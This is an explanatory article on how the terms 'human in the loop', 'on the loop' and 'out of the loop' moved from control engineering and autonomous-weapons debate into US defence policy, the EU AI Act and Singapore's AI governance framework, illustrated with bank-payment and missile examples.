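# Human in, on and out of the loop: how a military vocabulary came to describe AI oversight

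## What the three terms mean and where the loop comes from

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe a person's role in relation to an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system's action or decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or supervises the system's individual actions. The first phrase comes from control engineering, where the loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. The set of three became widely known through the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners sorted weapons into these categories in 2012. The terms now appear in AI regulation, in software products and in writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

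A bank could run its payment system in any of the three ways. Suppose a customer orders a transfer of £4,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the bank's software scores the transfer for signs of fraud. In the first arrangement, the transfer waits in a queue until a clerk reads it and presses a release button. This is an approval step, where nothing happens until a person says yes. In the second, the clerk sees a notice on screen and has ten minutes to press a stop button. If the clerk doesn't press it, the software sends the money. This is veto power, where the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. In the third, the software releases and blocks payments by itself, and the clerk sees at most a monthly total.

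The clerk's screen might look almost the same whether she has to approve each payment or can only veto it, with the same score and the same customer's name. But if she is away at lunch, a payment that needs her approval waits, while one she could have vetoed goes out. The wait is a nuisance for a customer trying to buy a car, but sending the payment is much worse if a fraudster entered the order. Approval also takes some of the clerk's time on every transfer, so the number of clerks limits the number of payments. One clerk with a veto can cover far more payments, but she has to spot the bad one herself within ten minutes.

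Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, defines the human on the loop in much the same way, as someone who oversees the system and may override it. The entry also proposes a fourth arrangement, in which the system consults a person on a small, random share of its actions and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. At the bank, a clerk might decide on one payment in a thousand, while the software acted on its prediction of her decision for the rest. This arrangement is attractive because human time is expensive and human answers are slow.

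### The control loop

A control loop senses, decides, acts, then senses again. A thermostat set to 20°C measures the room at 18°C, compares the two figures and switches the heating on. The room warms, the next measurement is higher, and at 20°C the thermostat switches the heating off. The loop is the path of cause and effect from the thermometer to the heater and back through the air in the room. Engineers call the returning part feedback. An autopilot holding a compass heading works the same way, with a compass in place of the thermometer and a rudder in place of the heater.

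Such devices are much older than electronics. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* begins with the water clocks of the ancient world, then covers the temperature regulators, mills and steam engines of the seventeenth century and after. Servomechanisms, which drive a part such as a rudder to a commanded position, appeared in the nineteenth century for steering ships and were later used in autopilots. Nineteenth-century engineers also knew that feedback can increase an error. A correction that is too strong or too late carries the ship past its heading, the next one carries it too far the other way, and the swings may grow. Towards the end of the century, Routh in England and Hurwitz in Switzerland independently developed a mathematical test for whether a system would settle.

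A pilot flying by hand occupies the autopilot's place in this circuit. She reads the heading, compares it with the one she wants, moves the controls and reads the heading again. During the Second World War psychologists at Cambridge University worked on the design of aircraft and armoured vehicles, and they studied how people perform at such controls. Engineers wanted to know whether a vehicle with a person steering it would be stable, and for that they needed an equation for the person. A very simple one is

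$$u(t) = K\,e(t-\tau)$$

where *e* is the error the pilot sees (the gap between the wanted and the actual heading), *τ* is her reaction delay, *K* is the strength of her response and *u* is the resulting movement of the controls. A large *K* together with a long *τ* can make the aircraft swing from side to side, for the same reason that the badly steered ship does.

Engineers in this tradition wrote of a "man in the loop" and drew diagrams showing where in the loop to put him. They meant the phrase literally, since the person was a working part of the circuit and the rudder would not move without him. Simulation engineers still use "human in the loop" in a related sense, for a simulator with a live person at the controls.

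Computers also let a person supervise a control loop rather than act inside it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C doesn't switch the heater on and off herself. She is part of a slower, outer loop in which she feels cold, turns the dial, waits an hour and perhaps turns it again. Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors the result and occasionally takes over.

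### Ten levels, four functions

Robot arms on undersea vehicles made the supervisor's position a practical problem. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what was known about how people control such vehicles and their arms from a distance, with computers doing varying amounts of the work. Around that time, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building an arm that could run a stored program when the operator pressed one button, for instance to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

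Neither "automatic" nor "manual" describes such an arm well. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook, explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but according to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended them to.

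The scale has ten levels. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints it in the short form that most later writers use. Each level has a nearest equivalent among the three loop terms:

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | In the loop |
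| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop (approval step) |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop (veto power) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if the person can still stop or change the action, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
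| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The bank's approval step is at level 5 and its veto is at level 6. Whether a person at level 7 still supervises depends on whether the action can be undone. A clerk who hears of a transfer a second after it has left still supervises if she can recall it, but an operator who hears of a missile launch a second afterwards may have nothing left to do. The first five levels are all "in the loop", but the person's work varies a good deal among them. At level 2 the clerk looks through everything the bank might do about a suspicious transfer, such as releasing it, telephoning the customer or freezing the account, while at level 5 she approves or rejects a single proposal.

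The ten levels mostly concern how someone chooses an action and who sets it going. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) widened the picture to the whole task. Automation, they argued, changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can burden them with new work of coordination, so a designer needs a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four functions:

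1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision or action
4. carrying the action out.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. One bank's software might collect the customer's payment history, calculate the fraud score and propose a release, then wait for the clerk's approval before sending the money. Another bank's software might collect the same history, leave the clerk to assess it and decide, and then send the money. The two banks automate the first and last functions to the same degree but differ on the middle two.

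A system can be described by its degree of automation on each of the four functions. With ten degrees for each function, there are 10,000 possible combinations. The three loop terms reduce these to three positions on a single scale, based only on whether a person must approve the last part of the task, can veto it in time, or can do neither. On that scale, both banks have a human in the loop.

### Lost awareness and automation bias

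Psychologists who study automation use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a condition of the person. The worry behind the term is older than the term itself. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the very problems with its human operator that it was meant to eliminate. Designers typically left the operator to handle abnormal conditions. But someone who rarely runs the plant gradually loses the skill to run it, along with a detailed sense of what it is doing, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

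In 1995 the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this "out-of-the-loop performance problem" in an experiment. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people took longer to make decisions when they had low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around them and what it meant. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the automation was working.

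Endsley and Kiris linked the problem to lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback to the operator. They also pointed to the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it. Similarly, someone who has been driven to a friend's house five times may still be unable to find the way when driving there themselves.

So one person can be on the loop and out of it at once. A clerk who can veto payments is on the loop because of how the bank has set up its software. After three quiet hours of watching payments go by, she may be out of the loop in Endsley and Kiris's sense, even though she can still stop a payment. One response was to look for arrangements between manual and automatic control that would keep people occupied with the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes that researchers had usually given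 each task either to the person or to the machine, and tests a range of intermediate levels in a simulated control task.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It often occurs together with the out-of-the-loop problem but is a different weakness. Suppose the fraud software marks a transfer green, while a note on the same screen records that the customer reported her phone stolen that morning. A clerk who releases the money has shown automation bias. This can happen even if she is alert, well practised and has read the note. The out-of-the-loop problem is clearest when the machine fails and a person must carry on alone, whereas automation bias occurs only while the machine is still making suggestions. It can therefore affect an approval step, where a person looks at every case, as easily as a veto.

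### Three lines of use

Current writing on AI uses "human in the loop" for several roles at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this to three uses of the term that have merged. The first comes from aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm. The second comes from autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, above all the use of force. The third comes from machine learning, where people supply the labels and corrections that a model learns from. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps on someone's behalf, and its user may fill all three roles with one click. If she refuses the agent's request to delete a folder, she prevents a loss and withholds permission, and her answer may help train the next version if the developer records it.

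General definitions of "human in the loop" now cover several kinds of involvement. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to AI systems that include human feedback or intervention as part of their operation. It lists giving guidance, correcting errors and making final decisions as possible human roles. Only making final decisions necessarily gives a person the power to block an action.

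Technology companies use the phrase just as broadly. In 2025, Axios collected examples in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*. Some executives meant people who give an assistant its instructions. Others meant people who check finished work, which is an approval step only if the work is held until they have checked it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could book restaurants and buy tickets, came closest to the engineers' strict sense, because it stopped at certain points and waited for the user to enter a password or payment details. Axios also counted the people who label data and score a model's answers during training. They work while developers are still building the system and may never see it in use.

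## Autonomous weapons: the campaigners' three categories and the Pentagon's own terms

The US Air Force predicted a shift from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop" before campaigners made the phrases widely known. Its 2009 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* forecast that humans would increasingly be on the loop, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. It also predicted that advances in AI would let systems make combat decisions, within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input.

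*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes this forecast and several others. In 2004 the US Navy had imagined undersea vehicles that could find and destroy an enemy by themselves, though it admitted the idea was futuristic. An American roadmap for ground vehicles gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. The Department of Defense stated that, for the foreseeable future, people would keep control over which individual targets to attack with lethal force. Britain's Ministry of Defence gave a similar assurance in 2011, but only about what it "currently" intended. Human Rights Watch welcomed these statements but pointed out that both governments could still change their policy as the technology improved.

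### The three categories in *Losing Humanity*

The campaigners wanted an international ban, so they had to explain which weapons it would cover. They began with a division that, by their own account, was already common:

- **Human-in-the-loop weapons** need a person's command before they can pick a target or attack it.
- **Human-on-the-loop weapons** pick and attack targets themselves, while an operator oversees them and can override what they do.
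- **Human-out-of-the-loop weapons** pick and attack targets with no human involvement at all.

The armed drones of the time had a human in the loop, because a person made the final decision to fire. The proposed ban covered "fully autonomous weapons", which Human Rights Watch defined to include all out-of-the-loop weapons and those on-the-loop weapons where supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. So as early as 2012, whether the ban would apply to an on-the-loop weapon depended on how much supervision the operator could really give, but the definition sets no minimum number of seconds for a veto and no maximum number of weapons per operator.

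Weapons already in service showed how hard this is to judge. In 2005 the United States sent a rapid-firing gun called C-RAM to its bases in Iraq to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication described a human operator who certifies the target, which sounds like an approval step. But P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, described an operator with only a veto and half a second in which to use it. He added that few operators were willing to challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgment. In his view, the human took part in the decision mainly by programming the gun beforehand. The two accounts might describe different C-RAM settings.

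Human Rights Watch still didn't count C-RAM as fully autonomous, for reasons that had little to do with the operator. It called C-RAM and similar defences "automatic" because they run through a programmed sequence in a structured setting, and it thought they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and shoot at munitions. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on where the gun is and what it shoots at, so a mobile weapon that targeted people and gave its operator the same half-second veto would presumably have fallen under the ban.

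Other systems in *Losing Humanity* are hard to classify for different reasons. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, recommends a response and waits for an operator to approve it, but the operator must decide almost at once. With Germany's Mantis gun, the operator "only has to monitor" the engagement, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If it didn't, the human was out of the loop.

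When the campaigners described South Korea's SGR-1, an armed sentry on the border with the North, it could fire only on a human command. An engineering journal had reported that the sentry also had an automatic mode. Switching to that mode could therefore take it out of the in-the-loop category without any change to the gun or the soldiers in the command centre.

### The Pentagon's three terms

Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the Pentagon issued a policy of its own. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The department replaced it in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps the same basic scheme. Neither version uses the loop terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on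 Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from April 2013, matches them to the directive's terms one by one:

| Loop term | Directive's term | What the directive's term means |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Human-supervised (2012) or operator-supervised (2023) autonomous weapon system | The weapon selects and engages targets itself, and an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |
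| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | Once someone has activated it, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |

The two sets of terms match only roughly. As Human Rights Watch noted, the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, so the last term in the table includes the one above it. The department looks first at who selected the target, and whether anyone can stop the weapon is secondary. It would therefore call a ship's gun autonomous if the gun picked out incoming missiles by itself, even with an alert sailor sitting by the stop button. The campaigners would call the same gun an on-the-loop weapon, and would consider how alert the sailor could really be before deciding whether it was fully autonomous.

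Read strictly, an out-of-the-loop weapon in *Losing Humanity* acts without any human input, yet somebody has to switch on or launch every weapon. The words "once activated" in the Pentagon's definition exclude that step, so the definition covers only what the weapon can do afterwards.

The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", which did not change the meaning because the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person. It also added a definition of a "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. This ruled out a looser reading from 2013, when Human Rights Watch described semi-autonomous weapons as engaging specific targets "or types of targets" that an operator selected.

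A change to the definition of "target selection" is harder to interpret. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which describes a decision. In 2023 the department redefined it as the identification of a target for engagement. In this sense, software that marks a truck as something to attack might well have "identified" it before anyone decides to attack it. Yet under both versions a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and point them out, as long as the operator decides whether to select one. The newer wording makes it less clear where the software's work ends and the operator's begins.

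### One missile under both schemes

Homing missiles show how the two schemes differ in practice. Suppose an officer on a frigate detects an enemy ship 90 km away and fires a missile that nobody can call back. The missile flies towards the ship's last known position, switches on a radar seeker near the end and homes in on a ship it finds there. At 300 metres per second the flight takes five minutes, and in that time a ship travelling at 30 knots can move about 4.6 km in any direction. The seeker must therefore search a circle of about 67 square kilometres.

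Under the directive this can count as a semi-autonomous weapon, thanks to a clause that both versions contain. It covers "fire and forget" missiles and those that lock on after launch, if they rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in the area the seeker can see when it switches on. So the classification depends partly on the traffic at sea and on what the crew do about it. If other ships are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is inside the circle is

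$$P = e^{-\rho A}$$

where *ρ* is the average number of other ships per square kilometre and *A* is the area of the circle. On an open sea with one other ship in every 1,000 square kilometres, the chance is about 94%. In a busy strait with one in every 100, it is about 51%. The officer can improve the odds by firing from closer in, which shortens the flight and shrinks the circle. The clause requires the crew to rely on such measures, but it gives no figure that they must reach.

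In the terms of *Losing Humanity*, the missile has a human in the loop because it delivers force only on the officer's command. But if a ferry enters the circle and the seeker locks on to it instead, the officer has commanded an attack, but not on the ferry, which nobody approved as a target or had a chance to veto. The human was in the loop for the launch but out of it when the seeker selected among the ships in the circle.

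The same missile can fall into different Pentagon categories depending on how the officer uses it. If she chooses a particular flotilla of three warships and lets the seeker settle on one of them, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, because the flotilla is a specific target group. If she fires it into an area with instructions to hit any ship of a certain class, the weapon is autonomous, because a class isn't a specific group. Calling both cases "in the loop" because she pressed the launch button obscures that difference.

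The loop terms do better on another variation, in which the missile has a camera and a link to the frigate. The officer can now abort the attack during the last stage of the flight if she sees the ferry, which could save everyone on board. The directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous with or without this veto.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Whatever the category, the directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command or operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Commanders may exercise this judgment long before an engagement. A commander who limits a weapon to one valley for two hours, and to vehicles rather than people, has used her judgment even if she is asleep when it fires. The 2023 version makes this clearer by requiring reviewers to check that a design allows for such judgment in the "planning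 and employment processes." It also requires the weapon to finish its engagements within a timeframe and area that fit the intentions of commanders and operators. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

The standard is weak because neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether a single operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet it. When the organisation reviewed the new version ten years later, it still found it unclear what level was appropriate and who would decide. It prefers "meaningful human control", the more common phrase in international talks, and objected that the revision had deleted several references to "control". An official explained at a briefing that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". The campaigners thought "control" was better because it covers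 both the mental judgment and the physical act. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the decision to select targets.

The directive also requires people to decide whether a type of weapon should exist. Under the 2023 version, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it. These officials approve the weapon's design and how it will be used, but they have no part in individual shots.

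Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons fire at objects and not at people. The 2023 version extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect drones and other remotely piloted or autonomous craft. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases.

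The directive describes how to get permission for a lethal autonomous weapon, and officials can give that permission without breaking the policy. Human Rights Watch was therefore generous when its 2013 review called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. It is hard to tell from outside how strict officials have been. In 2019 a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Human Rights Watch recorded that when campaigners asked in 2023 whether any had since done so, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

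### A phrase the directive leaves out

The phrase "in the loop" appears in neither version of the directive, though readers have often assumed it does. Even Human Rights Watch, after carefully comparing the terms, said the directive's basic requirement was that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2022 that the phrase was missing, though officials had spoken as if the policy required a human in the loop.

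The directive's content suggests why it does not use the phrase. A rule that a person must approve every use of force would have outlawed defences that American forces already relied on. In 1980 the US Navy first installed the Phalanx, the ship's gun from which C-RAM derives. The Navy described the gun as able to search for, evaluate, track and engage targets autonomously. Requiring a sailor to approve each engagement might use up the few seconds in which the gun can save the ship.

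The phrase would also have been too vague for weapons that do have an operator. An officer who launches a homing missile is "in the loop" whether she chooses a particular ship or specifies only a class of ship and lets the seeker select the target. A programme manager needs to know whether the officer must choose the particular ship, and the directive specifies this.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not select new targets by themselves if the radio link failed and the person supposed to be in the loop couldn't be reached. The 2023 version omits this requirement. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. That condition concerns the designer's intention, and a broken link is left to the general rules on failures.

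American nuclear policy does use the phrase. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This is more specific than most uses of the phrase because it identifies the decision, the person who makes it and the actions that need a human. Those actions include informing the president, so a system that produced the warning of an attack with no human involved would break the commitment, even if the president still gave the final order. Such a broad commitment was practical for nuclear weapons because, unlike defences against mortar shells, they are not fired several times a night.

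### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the order to revise

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures the US armed forces use to decide what to fire at. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines to address them but doesn't provide any.

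The doctrine's "in the loop" differs slightly from the usual meaning because it depends on who starts an action. With an approval step, the computer may start the action by proposing a strike that a person then accepts or refuses. Target-recommendation software works this way, and it is unclear whether it falls under the doctrine's account of current practice or of the future. "Human monitoring" is as vague here as it was for the Mantis gun, since it may or may not include the power to stop an action.

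When Bloomberg asked the Pentagon for comment, an official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing the present and the new chapter deals with the future, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine. But the first assurance applies only to "critical" decisions, and someone has to decide which ones those are. The second covers only AI, while Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy of any kind. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the department's own news service, reported an official's point, made when the department revised the directive, that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. A gun that follows fixed rules could select and shoot at a target by itself, and the official's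 statement about AI would still be true.

By then President Trump had ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline or what any new version contains.

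The White House memorandum doesn't use the loop terms either, but it brings back the idea of control. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition doesn't require anyone to approve anything in advance. A person on the loop could meet it, and so could someone who finds a mistake the next morning and corrects the software before its next mission.

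Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent them from using it. Bloomberg's report described a dispute of this general kind between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. The loop terms don't cover suppliers, even though a supplier that could switch off a weapon's software would have a veto over every operator who uses it.

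There is little agreement on what the new definitions should be. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change. It would count software as an autonomous weapon system if the software can select targets and direct drones or missiles against them without further human intervention. The paper argues that if an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without an operator, as the directive holds, it shouldn't matter whether the selection happens inside the drone or in a program that commands a hundred drones.

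Armies are under pressure to hand such work to software partly because it requires so many people. A typical strike with a small drone in Ukraine takes three to six, according to CSIS, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack. Armies that use hundreds of thousands of drones a month can't easily find that many people, and CSIS expects them to move operators onto the loop. The United States is also preparing to use uncrewed weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for the command in September 2026 and that its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027.

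The present wording may already cover some of what CSIS has in mind. Suppose a program picks out a truck and sends a drone to destroy it, with nobody approving the choice. The drone attacks only the target it receives, so a reviewer looking at it alone might call it semi-autonomous. But the directive requires that an operator, meaning a person, select the target. If the reviewer treats the program and the drone as a single system, they are an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition, because together they can select and engage targets without an operator.

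## Civilian regulation: the European Union and Singapore

Civilian regulators took up the loop terms in 2019. In January, Singapore's data protection authority published a voluntary framework that sorted commercial AI systems by whether humans were in, over or out of the loop. In April, an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines that defined in the loop, on the loop and a newer term, human in command. Singapore later tightened its definitions but kept the terms. The European Union dropped the terms when it wrote its AI Act and imposed a duty of "human oversight" instead.

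### The European guidelines of 2019

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* list seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight, and define three ways to provide the oversight:

- **Human in the loop** means that a person is able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
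- **Human on the loop** means that a person is able to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation.
- **Human in command** means that people are able to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and economic effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a given situation.

*European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, repeats the guidelines' reservation that human-in-the-loop oversight is often neither possible nor desirable.

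The European definition of "on the loop" differs from the military one, in which an operator can override a weapon in action. In the European definition, humans intervene while engineers are designing the system, and afterwards they only monitor it. Suppose an engineer at the bank sets the threshold for a suspicious payment in March, and the software goes live in April. If she then reads a monthly report on its performance, she is on the loop in the European sense, though she cannot stop a payment.

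The clerk with ten minutes to veto a transfer also changes category. Under the guidelines she is in the loop, because she can intervene in every decision the software makes, even though the payment doesn't wait for her approval. An approval step and a veto over every payment therefore get the same label. The guidelines list the power to override a decision under "human in command", together with the choice not to use an AI system at all.

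There was a good reason to include design in the definition, because the people who set a threshold may affect more payments than any clerk, much as C-RAM's programmers arguably decided more than its operator. But under the wider definition, someone who reads that a system has a human on the loop can't tell whether anybody can stop it.

The group didn't require any one of the three arrangements. Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI*, another law firm's summary, explains that the choice depends on the system's intended use and risks. The guidelines add that, other things being equal, a system that people can oversee less needs more extensive testing and stricter governance.

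In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission described four kinds of oversight without using the loop terms. A person might have to confirm a refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect. The refusal of a credit card application might take effect at once, with a person available to review it afterwards. Someone in a driverless car might have a stop button. Designers might also build in a limit, so that the car stops driving itself when its sensors can't see well. The credit card example doesn't clearly fit any of the loop terms, because the review comes after the decision and probably only if the customer complains.

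### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. Designers must make these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page uses none of the loop terms. An engineer who intervened only at design time could be on the loop under the 2019 guidelines, but her work alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14.

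Design still matters under Article 14 because it makes oversight possible while the system is running. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

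A company that sells software for ranking job applications could build in a screen showing which parts of a CV lowered an applicant's score, and a control that lets a recruiter reverse a rejection. It could also instruct employers to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications each week, though the software cannot enforce this. Article 26 separately requires an employer that buys the product to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

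The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, are more specific about what providers might build. According to Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have operational constraints that it can't itself override, and should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

Article 14 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

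1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the system's output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The loop terms deal only with the powers in items 4 and 5. The other three items concern what the overseer knows and how well she can judge. A clerk who has lost track of what the software is doing still has her stop button, but she can't do the monitoring described in item 1.

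Item 2 is the weakest. A provider can warn the recruiter, on the screen and in the manual, that people rely too much on rankings like the one in front of her, and she may understand this but still do it. Article 14 requires the provider to make this awareness possible, but it doesn't require evidence that anyone overrules the software when it is wrong.

Nothing on the list requires a person to approve the system's output before it takes effect. Article 14 would often allow a system to act first, as long as a competent person could stop it or reverse the result, so most of the article can be read as granting veto power. Other laws may require more. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing.

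*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports AI governance practitioners' view that oversight isn't meant to be a catch-all for managing risk. Oversight depends on someone with enough knowledge, training and authority to notice that something is wrong.

### Two people for one identification

Article 14 does contain one approval step, for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people from a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a football club's system matches a man at the gate to a list of banned supporters, stewards may not turn him away on that basis until both checkers have confirmed the match.

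How much the second person adds depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that one checker accepts a wrong match, and let *r* be the correlation between the two checkers' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always err together. The chance that both accept it is

$$P = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If each checker would accept a fifth of wrong matches, one checker lets through 200 of every 1,000 wrong matches, and two independent checkers let through 40. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, two checkers let through 120, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker makes no difference. The requirement to check "separately" should at least stop the second checker from simply copying the first. It doesn't help when both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same high confidence score from the software, because automation bias would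 then mislead them both.

The Act's drafters wanted a stricter rule because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, but they also tried to keep the burden light. Recital 73 allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggests that it may be enough for the system to log their confirmations automatically. A log would prove that two people confirmed the match, but it would be much weaker evidence that they looked at it carefully.

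The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception lets legislators remove the approval step in some of the settings where a wrong identification can do the most damage, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery and medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

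### Singapore's three terms

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance for companies. *Singapore’s AI Governance Framework* (2019), a blog post written a few months after the first edition, summarises the three models as full human control, partial control and full control by the AI system. The middle one, "human over the loop", then meant that a person could adjust the system's parameters. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) clarified the term a year later, in the second edition.

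PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes a person "over the loop" as someone who monitors or supervises the system, can adjust parameters while it runs, and can take control when something unexpected or undesirable happens. It uses "on the loop" as another name for the same arrangement, and "in the loop" and "out of the loop" in their usual senses.

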